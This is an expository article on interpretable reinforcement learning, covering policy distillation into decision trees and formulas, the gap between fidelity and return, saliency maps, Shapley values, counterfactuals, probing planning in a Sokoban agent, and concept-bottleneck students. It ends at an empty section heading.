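# Explaining reinforcement learning policies with simpler student models, and how the student's architecture affects the explanation

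## Policies, teachers, students and explanations

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error to make a sequence of decisions. The agent receives a numerical reward after each action in its environment and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. Its policy is the rule it learns for turning what it observes into an action. In most current systems the policy is a neural network, often with hundreds of thousands of weights or more, and nobody can tell from the weights why a driving agent, for example, brakes or turns left.

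One response is to train a simpler model to copy the network, and then to read the copy. The copy may be a decision tree, a formula, a short program or a small network. Saulières (2025), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, counted 34 works that take this route, half of them with decision trees, and 54 that learn an understandable policy directly. Such a copy may not explain the original, because two models can arrive at the same actions in different ways.

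### The decision problem

Researchers describe an agent's task as a Markov decision process (MDP), which has a set of states, a set of actions, a transition rule that gives the probability of each next state after the agent acts, and a reward function. The textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* explains that "Markov" means the state must contain everything about the past that affects the future.

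A small standard task is Gymnasium's *Mountain Car*, from a widely used library of practice environments. A car sits in a valley and has to reach a flag on the hill to its right. The state is two numbers, the car's position x (from −1.2 to 0.6) and its velocity v (from −0.07 to 0.07). Position alone would fail the Markov condition, since a car at a given spot may be rolling either way. There are three actions: push left (0), coast (1) and push right (2). At each step the environment computes

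$$v' = v + 0.001\,(a-1) - 0.0025\cos(3x), \qquad x' = x + v'$$

and keeps both numbers within their ranges. Gravity's pull along the slope can reach 0.0025, two and a half times the force of the engine, so a car at rest near the bottom cannot simply drive up. It has to rock back and forth to gather speed.

Every step gives a reward of −1, and the episode ends at the flag or after 200 steps. The return is the total reward, so a run of 120 steps has a return of −120, and the best policy reaches the flag in the fewest steps. To keep the return finite in tasks without a natural end, researchers usually multiply a reward t steps ahead by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is a little below 1.

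Two functions measure how good a situation is under a policy π. The state value V(s) is the expected return if the agent starts in state s and follows π. The action value Q(s, a) is the expected return if the agent first takes action a, even if π would choose differently, and then follows π. Suppose the agent needs 90 more steps to reach the flag under π, so V = −90, and one push the wrong way would raise this to 94. Then Q for that push is −94. The difference Q − V, called the action's advantage, is −4, so deviating from π this once lowers the expected return by 4.

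### Copying a policy

The policy to be explained is the teacher, and the simpler model trained to copy it is the student. Training the student to reproduce the teacher's actions, or its probabilities for each action, is called policy distillation. The term comes from Rusu, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues (2015), who used the method in *Policy Distillation* to make networks smaller, not to explain them. Their teachers were deep Q-networks, which estimate Q for every action from the screen of an Atari game. The researchers stored the frames and Q-values from each teacher's play in a buffer, then trained a student on them with supervised learning. Students with a fifteenth of the parameters scored about as well as their teachers.

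Xing, Nagata and colleagues (2022), in *Policy Distillation with Selective Input Gradient Regularization for Efficient Interpretability*, give the general form of the training objective:

$$J = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \pi_c}\big[\,D(\pi_T(s), \pi_S(s))\,\big]$$

Here π_T(s) and π_S(s) are the teacher's and the student's action probabilities in state s, D measures how much they differ, and the average is over the states that some control policy π_c visits. D is usually the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the sum over actions of π_T(a|s) · log(π_T(a|s) / π_S(a|s)). It is zero when the two distributions are equal.

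In a state where the teacher's probabilities for left, coast and right are 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8, a student with probabilities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7 has a divergence of about 0.04. A student with 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4 has a divergence of about 0.33. Both students have "right" as their most likely action, so counting matching actions gives them the same score, but the loss is lower for the first student.

The choice of D affects how well the student performs. On the game Breakout, Rusu and colleagues' student reached 94.7% of its teacher's score when they trained it with this divergence, and 33.9% when they trained it to match the teacher's Q-values by squared error. Two actions often have nearly equal Q-values, so a student can rank them in the wrong order and still have a small squared error.

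The choice of training states also affects what the student learns. If the teacher chooses the actions during training, the student learns only from states the teacher reaches. Czarnecki, Pascanu and colleagues (2019) point out in *Distilling Policy Distillation* that a nearly deterministic teacher visits only a small part of the state space, and that the student soon leaves that part once it acts for itself. Methods such as DAgger therefore let the student act while the teacher supplies the correct actions.

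The most common check after training is action agreement, the share of states in which student and teacher choose the same action. Many papers call this fidelity. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *From Black Box to Executable Logic*, defines its complement, the disagreement rate. In that definition, the teacher's choice is its most probable action, with ties broken in a fixed order, and each state is weighted by how often the teacher visits it, with later visits discounted. Two papers that both report "95% fidelity" may have weighted the states quite differently.

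### Explaining the teacher or taking its place

People use the finished student either as a surrogate, which explains the teacher while the teacher continues to act, or as a replacement, which acts in the teacher's place. The literature often conflates the two. Saulières, for example, classifies every student distilled from an opaque policy as a "surrogate model", including some that their developers intended as replacements. But the two uses require different evidence, and a student can be suitable for one but not the other.

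A replacement has to collect a good return when it acts on its own, and people have to be able to read it, but it doesn't have to choose the same actions as its teacher. On the game Q*bert, one of Rusu and colleagues' students scored 155% of its teacher's result. This is a success if the student is meant as a replacement, but it would be a warning sign in a surrogate, because a student that plays so much better must be choosing different actions in some states.

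High agreement does not guarantee a good return either. Garrido-Merchán proves that a student loses at most 2·R·ε/(1−γ)² in return, where R is the largest possible reward and ε is the disagreement rate. With γ = 0.99 and disagreement in 1% of visits, the bound is 200R, which is the widest possible gap between any two policies, so it rules out nothing. The return lost to a disagreement depends on the advantage at stake in that state, and many disagreements barely reduce the return. When Garrido-Merchán computed the loss from those advantages on a small key-and-door puzzle, the bound was tighter by a median factor of about 13,700. That calculation needs a complete model of the environment. Without one, the practical way to test a student as a replacement for its teacher is to let it act and add up the rewards.

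A student used as a surrogate for its teacher must choose the same actions and base them on the same inputs. If the teacher brakes because of the car ahead and the student brakes because of the speed limit sign beside that car, an engineer who studies the student will learn something false about the teacher. Attribution agreement measures how far the two base their choices on the same inputs.

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) describes the best-known case, which comes from outside reinforcement learning. COMPAS is a proprietary score that US courts use in bail and parole decisions. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS's outputs, found that the linear model depended on race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race too. But age and criminal history, which such scores use, are correlated with race in the data.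 Rudin argues that COMPAS may depend on race only through those correlations.

Two models that agreed on every possible input would also respond in the same way to every change of input. But agreement tests cover only the states that were collected. If two inputs are correlated in those states, the student can rely on one where the teacher relies on the other without lowering its agreement score.

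A power-grid controller shows that, in reinforcement learning, a student can be a good replacement for its teacher without being a good explanation of it. In *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control*, Dmitruka and Freivalds (2026) trained a network to relieve overloaded lines on a simulated 14-substation grid by switching equipment between busbars, the connection points inside a substation. They then distilled the network into a decision tree with 100 leaves. Over 100 test episodes, the tree earned 23.3% more mean reward than the network and kept the grid running for the full three weeks in 59 episodes, compared with 37 for the network. The tree was a good replacement for the network, at least on this one small grid.

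The tree is a doubtful account of the network. It chose the network's preferred action in 78.3% of test states, and some of that agreement may come from predicting one very common action, since a single leaf covers 89.6% of the samples. More seriously, when Dmitruka and Freivalds shuffled the inputs one at a time to see which mattered, the network depended mainly on line loads and the tree mainly on which busbar each element was connected to. They note that shuffling can mislead when inputs are correlated, and these inputs probably are, because switching changes line loads. Even so, an operator who read the tree to learn why the network had switched a substation would get an explanation based on busbar connections, when the network's choice probably depended on line loads.

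The teacher had not finished learning and still picked its actions partly at random, whereas the tree always takes its top choice. Dmitruka and Freivalds offer this as one reason for the tree's higher reward, and it has little to do with trees themselves.

### What makes a policy readable

Writers on explanation usually distinguish interpretable models, which people can understand from their structure, from post-hoc explanations, which are produced afterwards for a model that stays opaque. Rudin wants interpretable models for high-stakes decisions and distrusts post-hoc explanations, because an explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, and one that agreed completely would make the original model unnecessary. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, is more tolerant of post-hoc methods because they let people learn something about an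 opaque model without giving up its performance, but warns that the explanations can be plausible and still mislead.

Every distilled student is made after the fact, but it can be used either to explain its teacher or to replace it. Once a student replaces its teacher in choosing actions, there is no longer a hidden original for it to misdescribe, and it is an interpretable model in Rudin's sense if people can read it. Rudin's objection applies to students used as surrogates, which explain a teacher that still chooses the actions.

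The usual definition of a model that people can read is Lipton's notion of simulatability. A model is simulatable if a person can take the inputs and the parameters and work through every calculation to the output in reasonable time. Lipton distinguishes two senses of the term, one concerning the effort of computing a single output and the other the effort of taking in the whole model.

A single decision in a tree can be much easier to follow than the whole policy. The power-grid tree has 199 nodes but a depth of 18, so an operator can trace any decision in at most 18 tests but must read all 199 nodes to understand the whole policy. Dmitruka and Freivalds also trained a random forest, a set of 100 trees that decide together. It earned almost exactly the same reward as the single tree but has 190,628 nodes. Although each of its tests is as simple as those in the tree, there are too many for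 anyone to trace a decision or read the whole policy.

Lipton concludes that no family of models is inherently interpretable, and that a deep tree or an unwieldy rule list may be less transparent than a compact neural network. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, measure the two senses. They write each policy as plain Python code, without library calls, so that all the arithmetic is visible, and record how long the code takes to choose an action and how many bytes it occupies. Both are proxies for human effort, and neither measures whether the inputs are meaningful to the reader.

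### A policy small enough to read

As an illustration of such code, Kohler and colleagues, whose work compares many kinds of student, print a linear policy for the mountain car. It computes one score per action from position x and velocity v:

- left = 0.969x − 30.830v + 0.575
- coast = −0.205x + 22.592v − 0.630
- right = −0.763x + 8.237v + 0.054

The car takes the action with the highest score. The entire policy consists of nine numbers and two comparisons. Every decision uses all nine numbers, so Lipton's two kinds of effort are nearly the same here.

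When the car is close to the bottom of the valley, at x = −0.5, and rolling right at v = 0.02, the score for "right" is 0.382 + 0.165 + 0.054, or about 0.60. The table gives the other scores, and the scores for a car rolling left at the same position.

| Velocity | Left | Coast | Right | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | −0.53 | −0.08 | 0.60 | push right |
| −0.02 | 0.71 | −0.98 | 0.27 | push left |

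The policy pushes the car in the direction it is already moving, which is how a weak engine builds up speed.

The formula is short enough that a reader can also find where that summary fails. Subtracting the score for "right" from the score for "left" shows that left scores higher than right when 1.732x − 39.067v + 0.521 is above zero. At x = −0.5, this requires a velocity below about −0.009, so the policy pushes the car to the right even when it is stationary or moving slowly left.

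The result is odder high on the right-hand slope. At x = 0.3 and v = 0.02, with the car climbing towards the flag, "left" has the highest score. Under Gymnasium's equations, pushing right from there would reach the flag in 11 steps, but the policy brakes and the car rolls back down. This doesn't happen when the car reaches that point with more speed, so the fault may never affect the policy's return.

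## Whether to explain the network directly or train a student

A neural network is far too large to check by hand the way one can check the mountain-car formula. To find out why it acts as it does, researchers can study the network directly or train a student to copy it. The right method depends on what they want to know.

| Question about the policy | Method | What the reader gets |
|---|---|---|
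| Which inputs mattered for this action? | Saliency map or Shapley values | A score for each input |
| What would have changed the action? | Counterfactual | A similar situation in which the agent acts differently |
| What does the agent tend to do? | Behaviour summary | Selected clips or episodes |
| How does the network arrive at its choice? | Analysis of internal activity | Information that the network holds and uses |
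| What rule does it follow overall? | Student | A tree, formula, program or small network |

Direct methods avoid the risk that a copy has different reasons from the original, but they can mislead in other ways.

### Saliency maps

A saliency map gives each input, such as each pixel, a score for its effect on the chosen action. Xing and colleagues set out the two main ways to compute the score. The gradient method measures how fast an output f of the network, such as Q(s, a), changes with input i:

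$$M_i = \left|\frac{\partial f(s)}{\partial s_i}\right|$$

The perturbation method alters the input, for example by blurring the image around one pixel, and compares the action probabilities before and after:

$$M_i = D_{KL}\big(\pi(s)\,\|\,\pi(s')\big)$$

Here s' is the altered state. For a network that outputs Q-values, the score is |Q(s, a) − Q(s', a)|.

Gradients are easy to misread when inputs have different ranges. In the mountain-car formula, "left" exceeds "right" by 1.732x − 39.067v + 0.521, where x is position and v is velocity. The gradient's magnitude is about 23 times as large for velocity (39) as for position (1.7), but velocity has a much smaller range (0.14 versus 1.8). Moving each across its full range changes the gap by 5.5 for velocity and 3.1 for position, which is less than a twofold difference.

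A gradient map needs one backward pass through the network, whereas a perturbation map needs a separate run for each region altered. Saulières describes a version that saves time by perturbing pixels in groups of five. Perturbation maps are slower but usually look better. Xing and colleagues trained an agent to fetch a green object in a small room with two distractors. The gradient maps were noisy and marked irrelevant parts of the room, while the perturbation maps marked mainly the agent and the green object. They therefore trained a student whose gradient maps resemble the teacher's perturbation maps. A map that marks the objects a person would look at may still be an incorrect account of the network.

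### Testing the stories people build on saliency maps

People tend to see a bright region on a saliency map and infer that the agent has a strategy. A well-known example is the claim that agents playing Breakout learn to aim the ball at a tunnel through the bricks. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) found 46 claims based on saliency maps in 11 papers, and only three of those claims came with further experimental evidence.

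They then tested three explanations themselves, using versions of two Atari games that let them change the game's state, such as the position of a wall, instead of blurring pixels. Blurring produces images that could never appear in the game, so a network's response to them may mean little.

The first test used the Breakout tunnel. If the agent recognised tunnels, the bright region should have followed the tunnel when the researchers shifted the bricks sideways. Instead, it faded when they shifted the bricks left and strengthened when they shifted them right. Moving the ball and paddle as well did not restore the pattern.

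The other two tests used Amidar, a maze game. The displayed score was often as bright on the map as the player's own figure, which suggested that the agent used the score to keep its place on a memorised route. When the researchers froze, reset or randomised the score, or made it count down, the agent's reward fell to different degrees, but the score's brightness barely changed. Enemies close to the player also seemed brighter than distant ones, as if the agent were watching for threats. But over 1,000 frames, brightness had no consistent relation to distance, and moving the enemies closer or farther away barely changed it.

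Atrey and colleagues concluded that saliency maps are a tool for exploration and cannot support an explanation by themselves. In Amidar, for example, the map highlighted the score, but it took an experiment to show that the score affected the agent's play, and the map did not show how the agent used it.

Later work has not overturned the conclusion. Saulières reports a study in which agents' maps came to resemble human gaze as the agents learned, but this resemblance does not show that the maps are correct. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) still describes the use of saliency for agents as mainly exploratory and proposes more systematic measurements. In *A Differentiable Atari VCS*, Maier, Bayer and Krauss (2026) argue that the underlying problem is the lack of a known right answer to compare a map with. They have rebuilt the Atari console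 as a differentiable program whose every step is known, so that researchers can check attribution methods against a real mechanism. They have not yet used it to retest maps of trained agents.

### Shapley values and hidden inputs

Altering one input at a time can miss inputs that back each other up. If either of two signals is enough to make an agent brake, hiding one of them changes nothing, and both get a score of zero. Shapley values, which come from the theory of cooperative games, avoid this by hiding the inputs in every combination. The value of input i is

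$$\phi_i = \sum_{C \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|C|!\,(n-|C|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(C \cup \{i\}) - v(C)\big]$$

where F is the set of all n inputs, C is a subset without i, and v(C) is the probability of the action when the agent knows only the inputs in C. In other words, reveal the inputs one by one in a random order, note how much the probability changes when input i appears, and average over all orders. The values add up to the difference between the action's probability with every input known and with none known.

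v(C) is difficult to define because a policy turns a complete state into action probabilities and has no defined output for a state with a missing velocity. Someone has to decide how to interpret a partly hidden state. Beechey, Smith and Şimşek introduced their approach in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2023). They use a small example in a longer paper, *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025), to show how much depends on this decision.

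Suppose two self-driving agents both turn right when they see a whole road sign, which gives a direction (right) and a distance (10 miles). Agent A follows the direction and guesses if the direction is hidden. Revealing the direction raises its probability of turning right from 0.5 to 1, whether or not the distance is already known, so direction gets a value of 0.5 and distance gets 0. Agent B turns right if it sees either item and guesses only if it sees neither. Whichever item is revealed first raises the probability from 0.5 to 1 and the other adds nothing, so each item gets 0.25 when averaged over the two orders.

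One could settle v(C) by training a new agent on the partial inputs, but that agent would be solving a different problem and might act quite differently. One could put a placeholder such as zero in the empty slot, but an ordinary network has never learned that the placeholder means "unknown". Beechey and colleagues instead average the policy over the states that the agent visits and that match the known inputs:

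$$v(C) = \mathbb{E}\big[\pi(a\,|\,S)\;\big|\;S_C = s_C\big]$$

For example, if the mountain car's velocity is hidden at x = −0.5, v(C) for "push right" is the average probability of pushing right over all the agent's visits to that position. *ReShap* (Qian, Guo and Zhao, 2026) uses the same definition alongside a distilled student.

Under this definition, an input that the policy ignores can still get credit if it is correlated with an input that the policy uses. In the earlier example of a car that brakes for the vehicle ahead, a speed limit sign that usually appears beside that vehicle would get some of the credit, so one cannot tell from these values which of the two the network responds to. The main alternative fills in the hidden inputs without regard to the known ones. This gives ignored inputs a value of zero, but it also evaluates the policy on combinations that never occur, such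 as a mountain car at top speed in a place where it never reaches top speed.

Shapley values also don't help explain a policy that always takes the same action. One of Qian and colleagues' agents for the game Ms. Pac-Man did this, so all its Shapley values were close to zero.

The number of subsets doubles with each extra input, and 20 inputs already have more than a million. *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (Beechey and Şimşek, 2025) reduces the computation by training one network to estimate v(C) and another to output the Shapley values. *EXPOSURE* (Farhadyar, Vogt and colleagues, 2026) uses a single network that can handle hidden inputs, both to choose actions and to supply the predictions that Shapley values need. Its explanations of expected return were more accurate in tic-tac-toe and Minesweeper, where the exact values can be computed. But the agent must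 have such a network from the start, so the method doesn't help an engineer explain an ordinary one.

### Counterfactuals and summaries of behaviour

A counterfactual explanation describes a similar state in which the agent would have acted differently. For example, when the mountain-car policy pushes left at x = −0.5, the counterfactual is that it would have pushed right if the car had been rolling left at less than about 0.009.

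Counterfactuals can help people find faults in an agent. *Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs* (Rachum, Amitai and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by Olson and colleagues on a Space Invaders agent that could not see the position of its own ship. The share of non-experts who identified the flaw rose from 57% to 90% after they saw counterfactual images. However, according to *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (2026), researchers have so far applied counterfactuals to reinforcement learning only in simple environments such as gridworlds and Atari games.

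Some counterfactual methods change the action or the policy rather than the state. *TalkToAgent* (2025) answers questions such as "why not action b?" by comparing the states and rewards that would have followed. *BXRL* (2026) describes a search for the smallest change to a policy that would give it a chosen return. The search can end at different, equally small changes depending on where it starts.

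A single counterfactual shows one place where the action changes. To learn the general rule, a person would need many counterfactuals, or a student they could read the boundary from.

A behaviour summary covers more of the agent's behaviour but explains less of it. Rachum and colleagues mention HIGHLIGHTS, a method that selects short video clips of the agent's most important moments. They also cite a study in which people watched visual summaries of Frogger agents with deliberate weaknesses and identified what each agent could and could not do. A summary is a sensible first step for someone who doesn't yet know what the agent does, but viewers have to infer the agent's reasons themselves. If a clip shows a car braking behind another vehicle and beside a speed limit sign, either could be the reason it braked.

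### Planning inside a Sokoban agent

Researchers can also examine the numbers that a network computes between its input and its output. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) used this approach to find evidence of planning that copying the network's actions would not have revealed.

Their agent plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in an 8×8 grid and can easily make a level unsolvable. The agent has no built-in model of the game for simulating moves. It is a recurrent network that carries an internal state from one step to the next and updates it three times before each move. Each of its three layers holds 32 numbers for each square of the grid.

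The researchers first trained linear probes, simple classifiers that take the network's 32 numbers for one square as input. The probes predicted whether the agent would later push a box off that square, and in which direction, far better than similar probes given the board itself. The network therefore held information about its future moves.

Next, they decoded these predictions for the whole board as the agent played. The arrows formed routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and the agent replaced some that turned out to be blocked. When the researchers made the agent wait five steps before moving, the decoded routes became more accurate.

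Finally, they tested whether the routes affected the agent's behaviour. They built levels with a short route and a long one, and added the probes' direction vectors to the internal state to mark the short route as unused and the start of the long route as planned. When they changed the last layer this way, the agent solved 98.8% of levels by taking the long route, compared with 27.8% when they added random vectors. For pushing a box along the long route, the figures were 80.6% and 4.1%. Changing the first layer had a weaker effect on boxes, with 56.2% compared with 31.5% for random vectors.

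A student trained on boards and moves could match this agent's usual choices without containing any plan. It would also miss the effect of waiting. After standing still, the agent solves some levels that it would otherwise fail, even though the board has not changed, so its moves depend on more than the board.

This kind of analysis takes a lot of work and some luck. Bush and colleagues had to guess which concepts the network might use, and it helped that Sokoban's grid matches the network's layout unusually well. They found similar evidence in a simplified Pac-Man game and in a different type of network, but they leave open whether agents learn to plan in less neatly structured environments. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) also describes the planning mechanism in a Sokoban network.

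### Agents built on language models

Some newer agents are language models that write out their reasoning and call tools, such as a search engine or a booking system. They leave logs that anyone can read, which seems to make these agents easier to explain.

Logs are useful for diagnosing failures. Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *From Features to Actions*, had a language model check runs on two agent benchmarks for faults such as misusing a tool or losing track of the state of the task, without telling it which runs had succeeded. Losing track of the state was 2.7 times as common in failed runs and went with a 49% lower probability of success. Attribution methods could show which kinds of fault tended to accompany failure, but not reliably what had gone wrong in a particular run. The original cause of a behaviour can also be hard to find in a log. *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution*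 (2026) reports that the cause often lies far from the behaviour itself, and that many unsafe behaviours have no single trigger.

The agent's written reasoning is weaker evidence than the record of its actions. Chaduvula and colleagues warn that this reasoning is a self-report, which may differ from what drove the behaviour. *Why2Speak* (2026) describes testing this by cutting the reasoning short or replacing it with neutral filler, then checking whether the decision changes. If filler leaves the decision unchanged, the content of the reasoning probably did not determine the decision.

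Explanations drawn from logs can also seem more helpful than they are. Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained a language model to play the negotiation game Diplomacy and looked for changes in its behaviour over training. One method used language models to summarise the logs and propose hypotheses. The other passed the logs through a separate language model, broke that model's internal activity into recognisable features, and grouped similar features together. Three developers of the Diplomacy environment rated the hypotheses from summaries as the most helpful. But only 3 of the 14 hypotheses from summaries significantly helped a language model tell early samples from late ones, compared with 26 of the 29 groups of features. Even the features that helped describe the text of the logs, not the internal workings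 of the agent that wrote them.

Neither Chaduvula and colleagues nor Yan and colleagues distil their agents into readable students, and it is unclear how well distillation would work for such agents. A decision tree needs a fixed list of inputs and actions, but a single Diplomacy game is about 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) long, and the agent's actions include free-text messages. A student might be able to imitate a narrower choice, such as which tool the agent calls next, if someone first turned the log into a short list of features.

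Language models can also write explanations of conventional agents. *Evaluating the effectiveness of LLMs for explainable deep reinforcement learning* (Belouadah, Ruiz-Rodríguez and colleagues, 2025) tested this by giving models the state, the action and a score for each input in two simple control tasks. Such explanations can be no more reliable than those scores. With ordinary step-by-step prompting, the models often made reasoning errors, but further training on good explanations helped smaller models considerably.

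### From the question to the method

Rachum and colleagues know of no study that compares the methods on the same controlled set of broken agents. They have designed a benchmark in which an AI coding agent uses each method to try to repair the broken agents, but it has no results yet. The steps below therefore rest on what each method can show and on the tests described above, rather than on a direct comparison.

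1. **Ask whether the network has to keep acting.** If not, train a student as a replacement and judge it by its return and its readability. An operator could run the power-grid tree in place of its network, for example, and read that.

2. **If the network stays and the question is about one decision, examine the network itself.** For images, use a perturbation map to find candidate inputs, then change those things in the simulator and see whether the action changes. For a short list of named inputs, compute Shapley values and report how they treat hidden inputs. If the question is "why not something else?", look for a counterfactual.

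3. **If the question is about behaviour in general, start with a summary.** Train a student as a surrogate when people need to know the conditions under which the agent takes each action. Mishra, Soni and colleagues (2021), in *Why?*, fitted a decision tree to a policy and used it to answer "why?", "why not?" and "when?" questions. One tree can serve for all three, provided that it shares the agent's reasons.

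4. **If the question is how the network reaches its choice, study its internal activity.** This requires access to the network's internals and a specific idea of what to look for. It is also the better option when the agent acts differently in the same visible state, because a student that sees only that state cannot reproduce the difference.

5. **For an agent built on a language model, begin with the log of what it did.** Treat its written reasoning as a hypothesis until cutting or replacing that reasoning changes the decision.

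## Choosing the inputs the student reads

A student with a simple structure explains little if its inputs mean nothing to the person reading it. For example, two decision trees can have the same number of tests, but a person can learn something about the game from a tree that tests whether the ball is above the paddle, and nothing from one that tests whether feature 7 exceeds 1.2.

The student can read different inputs from the teacher. If the teacher plays from the screen, the student can read a list of objects instead, as long as something can produce that list for every frame. Each training example then pairs the object list for a frame with the action the teacher chose from that frame. There are four main options for the student's inputs.

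| Inputs | A test the student might contain | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels | Is pixel (41, 60) brighter than 0.4? | A pixel's meaning changes from frame to frame |
| Features from the teacher's network | Is feature 7 above 1.2? | Nobody knows what feature 7 stands for |
| Named objects and positions | Is the ball's x above 90? | Anything missing from the list, such as a wall, is lost |
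| Concepts defined by people | Is the ball above the paddle? | Someone has to choose the concepts, and often label them |

### Pixels and the teacher's own features

An Atari agent typically reads the last four frames of the game, each shrunk to 84 by 84 grey pixels, for a total of 28,224 numbers. No single number represents an object such as the ball, so a decision tree that reads the pixels needs separate tests for every place the ball might be. Anyone reading the tree then has to work out what each pixel was showing at the time.

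The teacher's network has already condensed the picture, so a student can read the network's features instead, as the students of Qian and colleagues do with 16 unnamed image features. This makes copying easy, sometimes too easy. In many networks the last step computes each action's score as a weighted sum of the features h(s) in the final hidden layer:

$$Q(s,a) = w_a \cdot h(s) + b_a$$

A linear student that reads h(s) can copy the teacher's weights w and b. It will then agree with the teacher in every state, but a person who examines it will learn nothing about how the picture led to the action.

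Researchers can try to name the features afterwards. *Compositional Concept-Based Neuron-Level Interpretability for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a way to match each neuron's activity to yes-or-no statements about the state, or to logical combinations of them. In *Prism*, Pravetz (2026) sorted the features of trained agents into clusters and treated each cluster as a concept. Overriding the assigned cluster changed the agent's action in 69.4% of 2,500 trials, so the clusters affect behaviour. But the clusters have no names, so someone has to look at the states in each one and guess what they have in common. These guesses need testing just as much as the interpretations people draw from saliency maps.

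### Named objects in Atari games

For Atari games, researchers can get named inputs from OCAtari (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2023), a software package that runs the standard games and lists the objects in each frame. Each entry gives the object's category (such as "Pacman"), x and y position, width, height and colour. Some entries also include an extra property, such as the direction a skier is facing.

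OCAtari can fill the list in two ways. One method searches the picture for known colours in the places where each object can appear. The other reads the game's 128 bytes of memory and is on average 50 times as fast. To work out what the bytes meant, the developers tracked objects with the colour method during play, looked for bytes that correlated with the objects' positions, and changed bytes to see what moved on the screen.

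The two methods mostly agree. Over seven games, the memory method averaged an F1 score of 94% measured against the colour method. (F1 combines missed objects and false detections into one number.) Two neural networks that learn to find objects without labels scored 31% and 77%.

Object lists contain enough information to play many of the games. Agents that read only the x and y positions of moving objects in the last two frames did at least as well as pixel-reading agents in eight games. Comparing the two frames shows which way each object is moving.

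However, the lists leave some things out. OCAtari doesn't list the maze in Ms. Pac-Man, because the maze isn't in the game's memory. Within one maze, a student can partly make up for this, because the walls never move and Pac-Man's coordinates determine which directions are open. But the student's rules will then refer to coordinates, where a person would talk about walls, and they will fail when a later level has a new maze.

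OCAtari can also filter out display items such as the score. The Amidar agent described earlier played worse when researchers altered the displayed score, so a surrogate trained without the score would lack an input its teacher used.

The opposite problem is that a student may read information its teacher lacked. The memory method keeps track of ghosts while they blink off the screen, so it can give the student the position of a ghost that the teacher could not see in that frame.

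### Concepts defined by people

A list of positions still leaves the reader to do some arithmetic. To find out whether the ball is approaching the paddle, one has to compare four or more coordinates. A concept layer does this work first and passes on the answer. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, give the general form:

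$$x \xrightarrow{\;g\;} c \xrightarrow{\;f\;} y$$

Here g turns the input x into a short list of concept values c, and f computes the output y, an action, from c alone.

When the input is an image, g is usually a neural network, and it needs labels. People, or a simulator that knows the answers, mark each concept as true (1) or false (0) in a sample of states. Training then adjusts g to reduce the cross-entropy between its predictions ĉ and the labels c:

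$$L = -\sum_j \big[c_j \log \hat{c}_j + (1-c_j)\log(1-\hat{c}_j)\big]$$

With g fixed, f can learn to copy the teacher's actions. If f is a decision tree, its tests are about the concepts.

*Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning via Concept-Based Policy Distillation* (Bekkemoen and Langseth, 2025) brings concepts into policy distillation in this way. According to *Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning* (Raman, Milani and Fang, 2026), the usual procedure is to start from an opaque policy, pick some concepts, train a concept-based policy, then revise the concepts and retrain until the policy performs well enough. This takes expertise and many training runs, but people can then trace a bad decision to a wrong concept value and correct that value while the agent is running.

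Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues avoid much of the labelling in their own agents, SCoBots. They take the objects from OCAtari and use fixed formulas to compute relations between them, such as distance and speed. A small network learns to play from these relations, and they distil it into a decision tree. On nine Atari games, the resulting agents scored about as well as pixel-reading agents or better. The tree reads the same relations as the small network, so it has access to everything its teacher used, which is not guaranteed when the teacher reads pixels.

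Concept layers can also carry more information than their labels suggest. Suppose g outputs 0.55 for "the ball is above the paddle" when the ball is slightly above it and 0.95 when it is far above. A student can then use the score to measure distance, while a reader believes it only checks whether the ball is above the paddle. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) calls this information leakage and describes "hard" concept models, which round each score to yes or no before the next step. Rounding prevents this use of the score, but if the student was relying on the extra information, its agreement with the teacher will fall.

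### Which concepts to keep

More concepts make a student harder to read, so people have to decide which ones are worth keeping. Raman and colleagues propose that a concept matters if removing it would make the agent confuse states that need different actions. They measure the damage with ε, the largest difference in the value of any one action between two states that share the same concept values. If V\* is the value of the best possible policy and V_c that of the best policy that reads only the concepts, then

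$$V^*(s) - V_c(s) \le \frac{2\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

Like Garrido-Merchán's bound on lost return, this one is too loose to predict a loss in practice. But it does show that the goal should be to avoid merging states whose action values differ.

Their small example has four positions in a ring. Positions 1 and 3 give a reward of 1 per step, positions 2 and 4 give none, and the agent can move left, move right or stay. The agent needs only the concept "is the number even?", because it should stay at odd positions and move from even ones. The concept "is the number divisible by 3?" groups position 1 with 2 and 4, so the agent leaves position 1 when it should stay. With γ = 0.9, the average return is 9.5 with the first concept and about 9.1 with the second.

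Raman and colleagues turned this idea into an algorithm that picks a fixed number of concepts from a larger bank to keep the differences between merged states small. It recovered sets of concepts that people had chosen by hand, and the resulting policies performed as well or better. A person or a language model still has to write the bank, and the algorithm can't select a concept the teacher relies on if the bank doesn't include it.

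### Errors in the object detector

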